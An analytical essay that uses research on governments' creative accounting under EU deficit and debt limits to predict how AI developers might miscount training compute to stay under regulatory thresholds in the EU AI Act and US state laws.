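# What Evasion of Fiscal Rules Predicts About Gaming Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

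## What fiscal rules and compute thresholds count

A fiscal rule is a lasting numeric limit on a government budget total, such as a deficit of no more than 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. In both cases, legislators worry about something they cannot easily observe, such as unsustainable public finances or a dangerous AI system, so they pick a number that roughly tracks it and attach consequences to that number. Fiscal rules have existed long enough for economists to study how governments get around them. The first compute threshold was introduced in October 2023 by an executive order from President Biden, and there is still little evidence on how developers behave near one.

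In the 1990s, European Union (EU) governments that wanted to adopt the euro had to bring their debt under 60% of GDP or, if they owed far more than that, show that the debt was falling. Belgium owed far more. In 1996 its government carried out what von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, describe as a booking operation designed to show a declining debt level so that the country would qualify. As a result, Belgium's recorded debt grew by less that year than its deficit implied. Von Hagen and Wolff also cite a 1999 survey by Dafflon and Rossi, who found that numerous countries had used accounting tricks to get into the monetary union.

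### Deficit and debt

A government's deficit is what it spends in a year, including interest, minus what it takes in. Its debt is the total it owes. In the textbook version, this year's debt is last year's debt plus this year's deficit. For example, a country with a GDP of €400 billion might start the year owing €228 billion, spend €212 billion and collect €200 billion. Its deficit would be €12 billion, or 3% of GDP, and it would end the year owing €240 billion, or 60% of GDP. These percentages are the deficit and debt limits that EU governments adopted for the euro.

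The limits exist because a monetary union spreads the cost of one member's borrowing over all of them. Heavy debts put pressure on the common central bank to create inflation, and each government bears only part of the resulting harm, so each has a stronger incentive to overspend than it would with its own currency. The deficit limit carries more political weight than the debt limit. According to von Hagen and Wolff, a government that breaches the deficit limit loses face in a way that a government over the debt limit does not.

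The official definitions of debt and deficit differ from the textbook ones, and much of the later trouble comes from those differences. Debt is a gross figure, so a government that borrows €5 billion and leaves the money in a bank account adds €5 billion to its debt and nothing to its deficit. If it sells shares and uses the proceeds to repay bonds, its debt falls and its deficit does not change. Statisticians also record the deficit when a payment falls due but the debt when cash moves, so the sale of mobile phone licences improves the deficit in the year of the sale but lowers the debt only once the government has used the cash to buy back bonds.

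Fiscal figures also depend on which bodies count as the government. The EU's figures cover "general government", meaning central, state and local government plus social security, and can exclude state-owned companies. When a ministry puts money into an excluded company, the accounting treatment depends on the ministry's intentions. If it expects a market return, the money counts as the purchase of an asset and does not affect the deficit. If it is covering recurring losses, the money counts as a transfer and raises the deficit. Von Hagen and Wolff note that outsiders find it very difficult in practice to check whether governments have recorded these injections correctly.

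### Training compute

Computers train AI models by doing arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a decimal point. Each step is called a floating-point operation, and training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed would then be the speedometer reading.

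The simplest way to estimate the total is to multiply four things: the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of the chips' peak speed that the run really achieved, known as utilisation. Suppose a developer uses 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (a plausible round figure for an AI chip of the mid-2020s), for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

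16,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That invented run is five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and half the 10^26 threshold that American states use. With twice as many chips, 32,000, the total would be about 9.95 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation, just under the American threshold, and about 1.02 × 10^26 at 41%, just over it. Outsiders may be able to learn how many chips a company has and roughly how long a run lasted, but utilisation is recorded in the developer's own logs.

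A second method estimates compute from the model's design instead of the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them would be a warning sign. They also note that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different kinds of model and training.

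Lawmakers chose compute anyway because the alternatives looked worse. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Compute also correlates with performance, and it is expensive enough to keep universities and small firms out of the law's reach. Erben and colleagues add that it resists circumvention because, at least under current training methods, a developer who cuts training compute ends up with a weaker model. Yet they also warn that every definition of what counts creates an incentive to design systems that comply technically while escaping the spirit of the rule. Both claims can be true, and the comparison with fiscal rules has to establish how far each one holds.

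### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its own assessment.

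California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, in the copy that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose "foundation" model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must:

- publish a transparency report when releasing the model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
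- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

Under a second threshold, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

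New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, but neither is in force yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's 10^26 threshold and revenue test, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, which neither of the other states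 imposes. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

The American threshold stayed the same through 2026, but the rules about whom it covers changed, so comparing only the headline figures would miss the difference. New York's original act had a test based on compute spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators replaced it with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped a clause on distillation, which means training a model on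 the outputs of a stronger one, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Further change is likely. California's Department of Technology owes the legislature its first yearly advice on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and the statute directs it to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. The AI Act also provides for updates to the EU's figure. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They concede that efficiency gains are a reason against raising it, because increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold as developers learn to do more with less computation.

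None of these thresholds prohibits training a model. A developer that crosses 10^26 in California has to publish documents and report incidents, but may then train a model ten times larger. New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition, since a large developer there may not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but it can meet that condition with paperwork and a fee. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the intended function of thresholds as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. By contrast, a government that exceeds the EU deficit limit of 3% has broken the rule itself. A developer that stays under a compute threshold avoids only the cost and exposure of the duties, so any prediction carried over from fiscal rules has to allow for this weaker incentive.

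### Four choices behind every number

Anyone who writes a numeric limit must decide whose activity counts, what kind counts, when it counts, and who checks the figure. The EU's fiscal rules and the compute laws cover these points as follows.

| Choice | EU deficit and debt limits | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activity | Central, state and local government and social security; state-owned companies can fall outside | The provider or developer of the model |
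| When | Deficit when payments fall due; debt when cash moves, as it stands at year's end | EU: everything before deployment. US states: the original run and later modifications |
| What kind | Spending minus revenue; purchases of financial assets do not count towards the deficit | EU: pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning. US states: original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
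| Who checks | Governments report; Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, compiles and reviews | The developer does its own count; the EU requires notice to the Commission |

The state laws use different rules for whose revenue and whose computation count. California adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, to the developer's own. Its definition of training compute doesn't mention affiliates and refers to modifications "the developer applies" to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a court would count work done by a sister company, and ministries have faced a similar question about state-owned companies. New York excludes accredited universities engaged in academic research.

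Compute thresholds seem better protected against manipulation of timing. In California, a person becomes a frontier developer when they start training a model with the intention of using enough computation to cross the threshold, so the duties apply before the total reaches it. But intention is harder to establish than the date of a ledger entry.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend solely on which computation counts. Public estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first pass over huge amounts of text. The laws count more than that. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training, the later stage that improves particular skills. If a developer with that split used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, its full total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over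 the American threshold even though the usual estimate would put it under. The EU's list also includes synthetic data generation, in which one model writes training material for another. The American definitions do not mention it, so it is open to argument whether it belongs to the "original training run".

The two fields differ most in checking. Every EU government reports its deficit and debt, whether or not it is near the limits. California doesn't require transparency reports to include a compute figure, and a developer that believes it is below the threshold files nothing. Illinois requires an audit only after a developer qualifies as large, so a company whose own count is below 10^26 doesn't have to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the Californian approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices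 and government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. So far, though, the compute count that determines which companies are covered is mostly taken on trust.

### Creative accounting, substitution and false reporting

People tend to use "gaming" for several kinds of behaviour that call for different remedies. One is creative accounting, which changes how an activity is recorded but not the activity itself. The Belgian operation is an example, as is a subsidy that a ministry books as a purchase of shares. The accounts may comply with every written rule. A developer would be doing the same if it left its training programme unchanged but recorded part of the computation under a category that the law does not count.

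Substitution means that the government or developer actually changes what it does, so that it uses less of what the rule measures. From outside, this can look just like creative accounting. Von Hagen and Wolff cite work by Strauch (1998), who found that constitutional spending limits in American states shifted expenditure from the current budget, which was limited, to the investment budget, which was not. A state that hired fewer clerks and built more roads would have substituted, while a state that recorded its clerks' salaries as investment would have practised creative accounting. Budget totals alone cannot distinguish the two, so an auditor would have to check whether the roads were built.

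False reporting is stating a figure that the reporter knows is wrong. It is illegal, while the other two may not be, and catching it requires someone with the power to inspect the underlying records. The boundary is blurred for compute because there is no agreed way to measure it. In the 32,000-chip example, a developer that reports 40% utilisation when its logs show 41% has lied, and the lie puts it on the other side of the legal threshold. A developer that picked the lower of two defensible methods has only done creative accounting. California's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their own safety frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and, on a plain reading, does not mention the compute count.

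The analogy between the two kinds of rule is weakest for substitution. A government that really cuts its deficit to get under 3% has done what the rule was meant to achieve. A developer that builds an equally capable model with half the computation has also complied honestly, but the threshold then misses a model the regulator meant to watch. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, such gains were equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. Developers would pursue those savings even without a threshold, because computation is expensive, so a model that lands under the line is weak evidence that anyone was trying to avoid it.

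## When evading a limit costs less than obeying it

Economists have modeled how governments choose between obeying fiscal rules and evading them. *It Isn't Just about Greece* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014) describes three options for a government heading for a deficit above 3% of GDP. The government can raise taxes or cut spending, which satisfies the EU and the bond markets but may anger voters. It can break the limit openly and risk penalties. Or it can keep its policies and adjust the accounts, which avoids upsetting voters, the EU or the bond markets as long as the adjustment goes unnoticed. The debt keeps growing, however, and lenders may eventually demand higher interest.

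### Milesi-Ferretti's model

*Good, Bad or Ugly* (Milesi-Ferretti 2000, journal version 2004) models a government's choice between obeying a fiscal rule and evading it. The government is short-sighted and wants a larger deficit than is good for the country. The rule limits the measured deficit, which can differ from the true deficit because the government has some room for creative accounting.

Real cuts make the government less popular and limit its response to a recession. Accounting tricks harm it only if someone detects them, in which case its reputation suffers. The probability of detection depends on the size of the trick and on budget transparency, meaning how fully and promptly the government discloses its finances.

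A simplified version, which is not Milesi-Ferretti's own algebra, shows how the main results arise. Suppose a government wants a deficit of 5% of GDP and the limit is 3%. It must close a gap of 2 percentage points with some mix of real cuts, x, and hidden spending, y, so x + y = 2. Each further cut hurts more than the last, so let the cuts cost c·x²/2. Larger tricks are easier to spot, so let hiding cost k·y²/2, where k is high if the budget is transparent or if a scandal would do a lot of damage. The government's cheapest mix is the point at which a little more cutting costs as much as a little more hiding. That happens when c·x = k·y, which gives:

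y = 2 × c / (c + k)

| Budget | Cost of hiding | Hidden | Real cuts | Reported deficit | True deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | k = c/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 4.5% |
| Moderately transparent | k = c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% | 4.0% |
| Very transparent | k = 3c | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3% | 3.5% |

All three governments report the same deficit, but the rule has changed their real policies by very different amounts. *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2012) quotes Milesi-Ferretti's main proposition that, for a given cost of breaking the rule, a more transparent budget leads to more real adjustment.

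Governments also use more creative accounting when the limit is harder to obey. If cuts become twice as painful for the moderately transparent government, it hides about 1.3 points instead of 1. If a recession raises the deficit it wants from 5% to 7%, its gap from the limit doubles, and so does the hidden amount. *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord, 2004) found that gimmicks became more likely as deficit rules became more binding, which fits this pattern.

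Von Hagen and Wolff also conclude from the model that a legislator who expects some cheating should set a stricter limit. In the moderately transparent case, the government hides half of any excess over the limit and cuts the other half. To reduce the true deficit from 5% to 3%, the legislator would have to set the limit at 1%, and the government would then report 1%.

### Why more transparency is not always better

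Milesi-Ferretti found that budgets can be too transparent. In a recession, tax receipts fall and spending on benefits rises, so the deficit grows without any new decision, and this cushions the economy. Suppose the best deficit in a recession is 4%. In the table, the opaque government runs 4.5%, which is too loose, and the very transparent one runs 3.5%, which is too tight. The moderately transparent government runs 4%, because its accounting tricks restore some of the flexibility that the rule took away. As von Hagen and Wolff summarise the finding, more transparency is desirable only where budgets are very opaque to begin with.

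This result depends on the rule being too rigid. If the limit rose in recessions, governments could respond sensibly without tricks, and the case against transparency would be much weaker.

When budgets are opaque, a rule can do harm because it changes policy very little and makes the published figures misleading. De Castro-Valderrama (2021), in *Present-biased Government, Creative Accounting and a Pitfall in Balanced Budget Rules*, objects that Milesi-Ferretti measured welfare with a fixed formula and left out how households respond to fiscal policy. In her model, off-the-books borrowing raises the interest rate the government pays, so it uses gimmicks only while the benefit of extra borrowing exceeds the extra interest. Her simulations suggest that a deficit limit can fail to contain the debt and leave households worse off, because the larger interest bill forces later cuts in public services.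 A limit on total public debt worked better in the simulations because it also covered the borrowing that the deficit figure missed.

According to Alt and colleagues, a government cannot easily become more secretive, because outsiders notice and bond markets punish it. An AI developer, by contrast, has some control over its chance of detection, because it decides how much to publish about its chips and training runs. The benefit of leaving some room for evasion also looks smaller for AI developers, because hiding a harmless model saves some unnecessary paperwork, whereas hiding a deficit can soften a recession.

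### Breaking the limit openly

Manasse (2007), in *Deficit Limits and Fiscal Rules for Dummies*, modelled a government that can break a deficit limit and risk a penalty. An outside regulator imposes the penalty, which is proportional to the excess, with probability p. Manasse interprets p as either the chance that the regulator detects doctored accounts or a measure of how well the regulator withstands political pressure.

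Let e be the gap between the economy's output and its normal level, so that e is negative in a recession. Without a rule, the government would choose a deficit of ω − e, where ω is its political taste for deficits. As a share of actual output, this is approximately ω − 2e, since the same deficit is a larger share of a smaller economy. This share reaches the limit, x, when e = (ω − x)/2. If each unit of excess carries a penalty of φ with probability p, the expected penalty is pφ per unit, and the government would choose a smaller deficit, ω − e − pφ. That deficit exceeds the limit only when output has fallen by a further pφ/2.

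In good times the government stays under the limit without trying. In a deep recession it breaks the limit, though the expected penalty still restrains it. In between, it runs a deficit exactly at the limit. The width of this middle range of economic conditions is pφ/2, so if the regulator doubles either the penalty or the probability of imposing it, the range doubles too.

Governments could report deficits of exactly 3% unusually often even if they were all obeying the limit honestly. The same should be true of AI models trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, so a cluster of models there cannot by itself show that developers are miscounting compute.

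### A simplified decision rule for developers

A cruder rule than either model is enough for a first estimate. A developer should evade a threshold when:

cost of obeying > cost of hiding + probability of detection × penalty

This simplification treats evasion as all or nothing and the chance of detection as fixed, whereas in Milesi-Ferretti's model both vary with the size of the trick. The cost of obeying includes staff, testing, and the exposure from publishing safety documents. The penalty should in principle include lost reputation, but fines are easier to put a number on.

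Under the AI Act as amended up to July 2026, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules (European Commission, *Article 101*). It may also fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, so most fines would probably fall below the ceiling.

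For a firm with a turnover of €1 billion, a fine of 3% is €30 million. Assuming a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €3 million.

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifies what compliance costs, so that figure is also an assumption. Suppose compliance takes ten specialists at €250,000 a year each and €1 million of outside testing, or €3.5 million in all. If hiding were free, the firm would save €0.5 million by evading. The table repeats the calculation for other firms and gives the chance of detection above which evasion no longer saves money.

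| Turnover | Maximum EU fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Evasion stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | 23% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €3 million | 12% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million | 0.6% |

The table somewhat overstates the incentive to evade, because a developer caught by the Commission would have to comply as well as pay the fine. Hiding the compute would also save nothing if the Commission used its power to designate the model anyway. With a one-in-three chance of that, the €1 billion firm's expected saving would fall from €3.5 million to about €2.3 million, which is less than the expected fine.

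Fines also require intent or negligence. A developer that falsified its logs would risk the full fine, but one that chose whichever of two defensible counting methods gave the lower total might risk nothing, since the Commission would struggle to call that choice negligent. The fines therefore make creative accounting more attractive than false reporting, at least until the Commission asks a direct question.

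### California's weaker penalties

California's penalties are much smaller. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The state's Attorney General must sue to collect the penalty, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

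At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000. If compliance costs $3.5 million, the state would have to establish at least four violations to make evasion unprofitable, even if it were certain to catch the company and imposed the maximum penalty for each. A company that hid a covered model might well commit that many, since it would probably publish no safety framework or transparency report and send no risk summaries. But the statute bases each penalty on severity, and the company could argue that the omissions were all one mistake.

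The gap is wider for smaller companies. Morrison Foerster's summary and a bill analysis for the California Legislature both describe the civil penalty as applying to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, below the $500 million cutoff, still has duties, but the penalty they describe does not apply to it, so fines alone give it no reason to comply.

A legislator who cannot raise the maximum penalty can still choose which violations receive it. Halac and Yared modelled a society that designs a fiscal rule for a government prone to overspending and can punish it only up to some maximum. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for every violation, however small. The EU and California instead adjust fines to the seriousness of the breach. This is reasonable because courts might refuse to impose the maximum for a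 1% miscount, and developers might not believe the threat. But it means that a developer slightly over a threshold has less to fear than the maximum fines suggest.

If large companies comply with SB 53 anyway, fines are unlikely to be the reason. The deterrent in Milesi-Ferretti's model was lost reputation, which could easily be the larger cost here too. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue would lose 5% of a year's sales if customers learned that it had concealed a model from regulators. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss of sales is $5 million, fifty times the expected penalty for one violation.

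Employees also affect the chance of detection, because many know roughly how large a training run was. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous channels for such reports. These protections might not cover an employee who reports only that the company undercounted its compute, since that may not count as a catastrophic risk.

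### Which developers should be tempted

The fiscal models suggest several predictions about developers, all of which are inferences from the behaviour of governments.

Because compute thresholds do not prohibit training, a developer can obey the law either by accepting the duties or by training with less compute, and it will compare evasion with whichever of these is cheaper. The temptation should therefore vary with the planned size of the training run, as these examples for the American threshold show:

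- At 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer can escape the duties by cutting the run by 2%. This would probably make little difference to the model, so the developer has little reason to hide anything.
- At 1.3 × 10^26, it would have to cut the run by 23%, and under current methods that would probably weaken the model. The excess is still small enough that a favourable method of counting might cover it. The temptation to use creative accounting should be strongest around here.
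- At 5 × 10^26, it would have to hide four-fifths of the run, and a trick of that size is much easier to detect.

Responses to compute thresholds should also be easier to detect than responses to the fiscal penalties Manasse modelled. His penalty starts at zero and grows with the excess, so a government gains little by avoiding a tiny breach. The duties under a compute threshold all apply as soon as a developer crosses it. Some developers who would have landed slightly above the threshold should therefore drop below it, leaving a gap just above the threshold as well as a cluster just under it.

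Company size should matter too. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a safety framework takes about as much work for a company earning €200 million as for one earning €20 billion. The maximum EU fine grows with turnover, so the largest companies have the least to gain from evasion. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as targeting the largest AI companies, which are the ones the decision rule predicts will comply. Evasion is more likely among younger companies with modest revenue that have raised enough money for one very large training run.

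Evasion should also become more common when the cost of obeying rises suddenly, as it does for governments in recessions. The closest counterpart for a developer is probably a race to release a model before a competitor, when a few weeks of extra testing could cost more than employing the whole compliance team.

The cost of obeying would rise much more if a threshold banned larger training runs instead of only requiring paperwork for them. Suppose a law banned training above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer with a turnover of €1 billion expected a larger model to add €200 million in profit. A fine at the current EU maximum would be €30 million. The developer would profit from breaking the ban even if it were certain to be caught, unless the regulator could also stop it from selling the model.

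## What the gap between deficits and debt shows about evasion

A government that hides part of its deficit still has to borrow the money, and the borrowing often appears in its debt. Economists have therefore looked for creative accounting by comparing the growth in a government's debt with its reported deficit. They still disagree about how much the comparison proves.

### The stock-flow adjustment

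Suppose a country with a GDP of €100 billion starts the year owing €60 billion, reports a deficit of €3 billion and ends the year owing €65 billion. Its debt has grown by €5 billion, and the deficit explains only €3 billion of that. The remaining €2 billion is the stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit = (65 − 60) − 3 = 2

Twice a year, EU governments report to Eurostat the adjustments that reconcile their deficits with the change in their debt. According to Eurostat's *Stock-flow adjustment for the Member States, the euro area and the EU* (2024), these adjustments generally have legitimate explanations, though Eurostat monitors them closely. The table shows some common causes, with amounts in billions of euros.

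| What happens | Change in debt | Deficit | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sells bonds with a face value of 110 for 90 and spends the money | +110 | 90 | +20 |
| Companies owe 1 in tax in December and pay it in January | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| The currency falls, so foreign-currency debt is worth 1 more | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The government borrows 2 to buy shares for a pension fund | +2 | 0 | +2 |
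| The government borrows 2 to cover a state company's losses and books the payment as a purchase of shares | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| The government sells shares for 2 and repays bonds | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The bond and tax effects are not evasion, and they reverse on their own. In von Hagen and Wolff's example, the bond adds 110 to the debt at once because EU statisticians count debt at face value, although 20 of that is really interest. The interest accrues at 5 a year over the next four years, which raises the deficit but not the debt, so the adjustment is −5 a year until the cumulative adjustment returns to zero. Currency effects were small in the 15 countries that von Hagen and Wolff studied, generally below 0.2% of GDP.

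The two share purchases produce identical figures, although one leaves the government with a pension fund worth €2 billion and the other with shares in a company that has already lost the money. The payment to the company should have counted towards the deficit, but nobody can tell from the adjustment alone which purchase was which.

Von Hagen and Wolff checked whether ordinary saving could explain the adjustments by comparing them with nine countries' net purchases of financial assets in 1996–2002. The correlation was only 0.21 and was not statistically significant. That suggests ordinary saving was not the main cause, although the asset and debt figures treated lending between levels of government differently.

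Some evasion does not show up in the gap between deficits and debt. If a ministry moves a road project to a company outside general government, neither the deficit nor the debt includes the company's loan. The 2015 working paper *Fiscal Rules and Creative Accounting in the EU* also points out that a transaction that changes the deficit and the debt by the same amount does not affect the difference between them.

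Regulators have no equivalent test for training compute, because a developer counts its compute only once, while a government publishes two figures that should agree. A regulator would first need a control total, which is an independently known figure that the developer's itemised reports must add up to.

### Before and after the EU limits

Von Hagen and Wolff found that adjustments in the 15 countries averaged 1.56% of GDP a year between 1981 and 2003. If the adjustments were all timing effects and bookkeeping noise, they would average roughly zero over many years. To measure the cumulative effect, the researchers added each country's deficits to its initial debt (from 1980 for most countries and 1988 for Greece) and compared the result with what the country actually owed in 2003. The figures below are percentages of 2003 GDP.

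| Country | Actual debt | Debt implied by deficits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 45 | −19 | 64 |
| Greece | 101 | 58 | 43 |
| Denmark | 43 | 13 | 30 |
| Germany | 64 | 49 | 15 |
| Italy | 106 | 99 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 39 | 1 |

The two largest differences, in Finland and Greece, have different explanations. Finland used its budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt, and a banking crisis caused an adjustment of 12% of GDP in 1992. Greece had an adjustment of almost 19% of GDP in 1994, when its official figures first included the government's debt to the Bank of Greece. Ranking countries by this difference would therefore be a poor way to compare their dishonesty.

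The timing of the adjustments is more informative. On average, they fell until 1996, while governments were trying to show falling debt to qualify for the euro. Von Hagen and Wolff cite work showing that many governments did so by selling assets. Adjustments then rose again, to more than 2% of GDP in 2001. By then the Stability and Growth Pact, the EU agreement that enforces the limits after countries have joined, had shifted attention to the deficit.

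Von Hagen and Wolff reasoned that if governments were using the adjustment to hide deficits, years with large adjustments should have had small recorded deficits, but only once the limit applied. The correlation between the two was close to zero (−0.03) from 1980 to 1997 and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003.

They then estimated the effect with a regression that allowed for differences between countries and for the tendency of debt growth to persist from year to year. By the identity, an extra point of adjustment adds exactly one point to the debt if adjustments and deficits are unrelated, and less than one if governments use adjustments to shrink the deficit. Von Hagen and Wolff estimated 0.91 for the years before 1998, which they treated as equal to 1, and a figure 0.25 lower afterwards. An extra point of adjustment therefore went with a deficit about a quarter of a point smaller than before. When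 they excluded various groups of countries, including Greece and the countries that saved their surpluses, the reduction ranged from 0.18 to 0.40.

The effect was concentrated where the theory predicts. Among governments whose debt was likely to grow by more than 3% of GDP, it was 0.62 after von Hagen and Wolff excluded years of budget surplus. Among the others it was close to zero. The 0.62 estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 1.2. It could also be biased, because a country with a large adjustment is more likely to have fast-growing debt. Von Hagen and Wolff tried to correct for this by using earlier years' figures as predictors.

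Von Hagen and Wolff found the strongest effect for the cyclical part of the deficit, which is the part that a weak economy causes. After 1998, an extra point of cyclical deficit went with an adjustment 0.83 points smaller, compared with 0.20 points for the rest of the deficit. They see this as confirming Milesi-Ferretti's prediction that governments hide more when cuts are especially painful.

I would expect that prediction to produce the opposite sign.

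Statisticians calculate the cyclical part of the deficit from the state of the economy, so a government cannot shrink it by rebooking a subsidy. If governments hid more in recessions, the adjustment should have grown with the cyclical deficit, but it shrank. A more ordinary explanation is that governments use some of the extra tax receipts from booms to buy assets. That remains a guess, because the result held when von Hagen and Wolff dropped Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden, the three countries known to have bought assets.

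The comparison of periods also has weaknesses. The later period covers only six years, and several European governments auctioned mobile phone licences around 2000. A licence sale lowers the deficit before it lowers the debt, so it produces the same pattern as hiding a deficit, even when no one intends to deceive. The fiscal limits also seem to have changed real policy. In a simpler version of the regression, debt growth excluding adjustments was almost three points of GDP a year lower after 1998.

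### Euro membership, national rules and elections

A later study, *Fiscal Rules and Creative Accounting in the EU*, covered more countries and years, with data on 27 countries from 1991 to 2012. Adjustments were higher in euro members by about 2.4% of government spending, or roughly 1.2% of GDP if a government spends half of GDP. The difference persisted when the sample began in 2002, so it was not just a result of governments' earlier efforts to qualify for the euro.

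The working paper also separated national rules that limit deficits from those that limit debt, which should have opposite effects on the adjustment. In the opening example, a government worried about its deficit might record €1 billion of subsidies as share purchases. Its deficit would fall to €2 billion while its debt still grew by €5 billion, so the adjustment would rise from €2 billion to €3 billion. A government worried about its debt might instead sell €1 billion of shares and repay bonds. Its debt would then grow by €4 billion while its deficit stayed at €3 billion, so the adjustment would fall to €1 billion. Stronger deficit rules did go with larger adjustments and stronger debt rules with smaller ones, though the result for debt rules was only borderline significant.

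The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study, because random errors would be unlikely to produce them. The result for euro membership is weaker. National rules and euro membership change so rarely that the regression could not control for permanent differences between countries. Finland and Luxembourg, both euro members, have large adjustments because their public pension funds keep buying assets. They would raise the average for euro members even if no member government had hidden anything.

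Governments also use creative accounting for reasons other than fiscal rules. Reischmann's *Creative Accounting and Electoral Motives* (2016) studied 27 mostly rich countries from 1970 to 2011 and found more creative accounting before regular elections. Alt and colleagues found that deficit limits, elections and economic shocks all encouraged gimmicks, and that budget transparency affected how strongly governments responded.

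### Bunching around 3%

Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, looked for a response to the EU limit in the deficits themselves. They compared deficits under the rule with an estimate of what they would have been without it, using data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017.

Countries that adopt a deficit rule differ from those that do not, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Caselli and Wingender estimated how likely each country was to adopt the rule in a given year, using its past deficits, debt, income, inflation and other characteristics. They then compared adopters with countries without the rule, giving more weight to those that had seemed likely to adopt it.

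Under the rule, about 20% more of the observations lay between a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and a surplus of 3.3%. Of the extra observations, 86% came from countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits, and the rest from countries that would have had larger surpluses. Budget balances improved by 1.5% of GDP on average. The rule also appeared to restrain governments that broke it. For example, Italy had a deficit of 6.75% of GDP in 1996, and Caselli and Wingender estimate that it would have been 7.8% without the rule, assuming the rule did not change countries' ranking.

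This is bunching only in a loose sense. The range is more than seven points wide and includes deficits above the limit, so the study did not find a spike at 2.9% with a gap above 3%. Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, write that von Hagen and Wolff found that adjustments bunch just below 3%, but von Hagen and Wolff's paper does not test for this.

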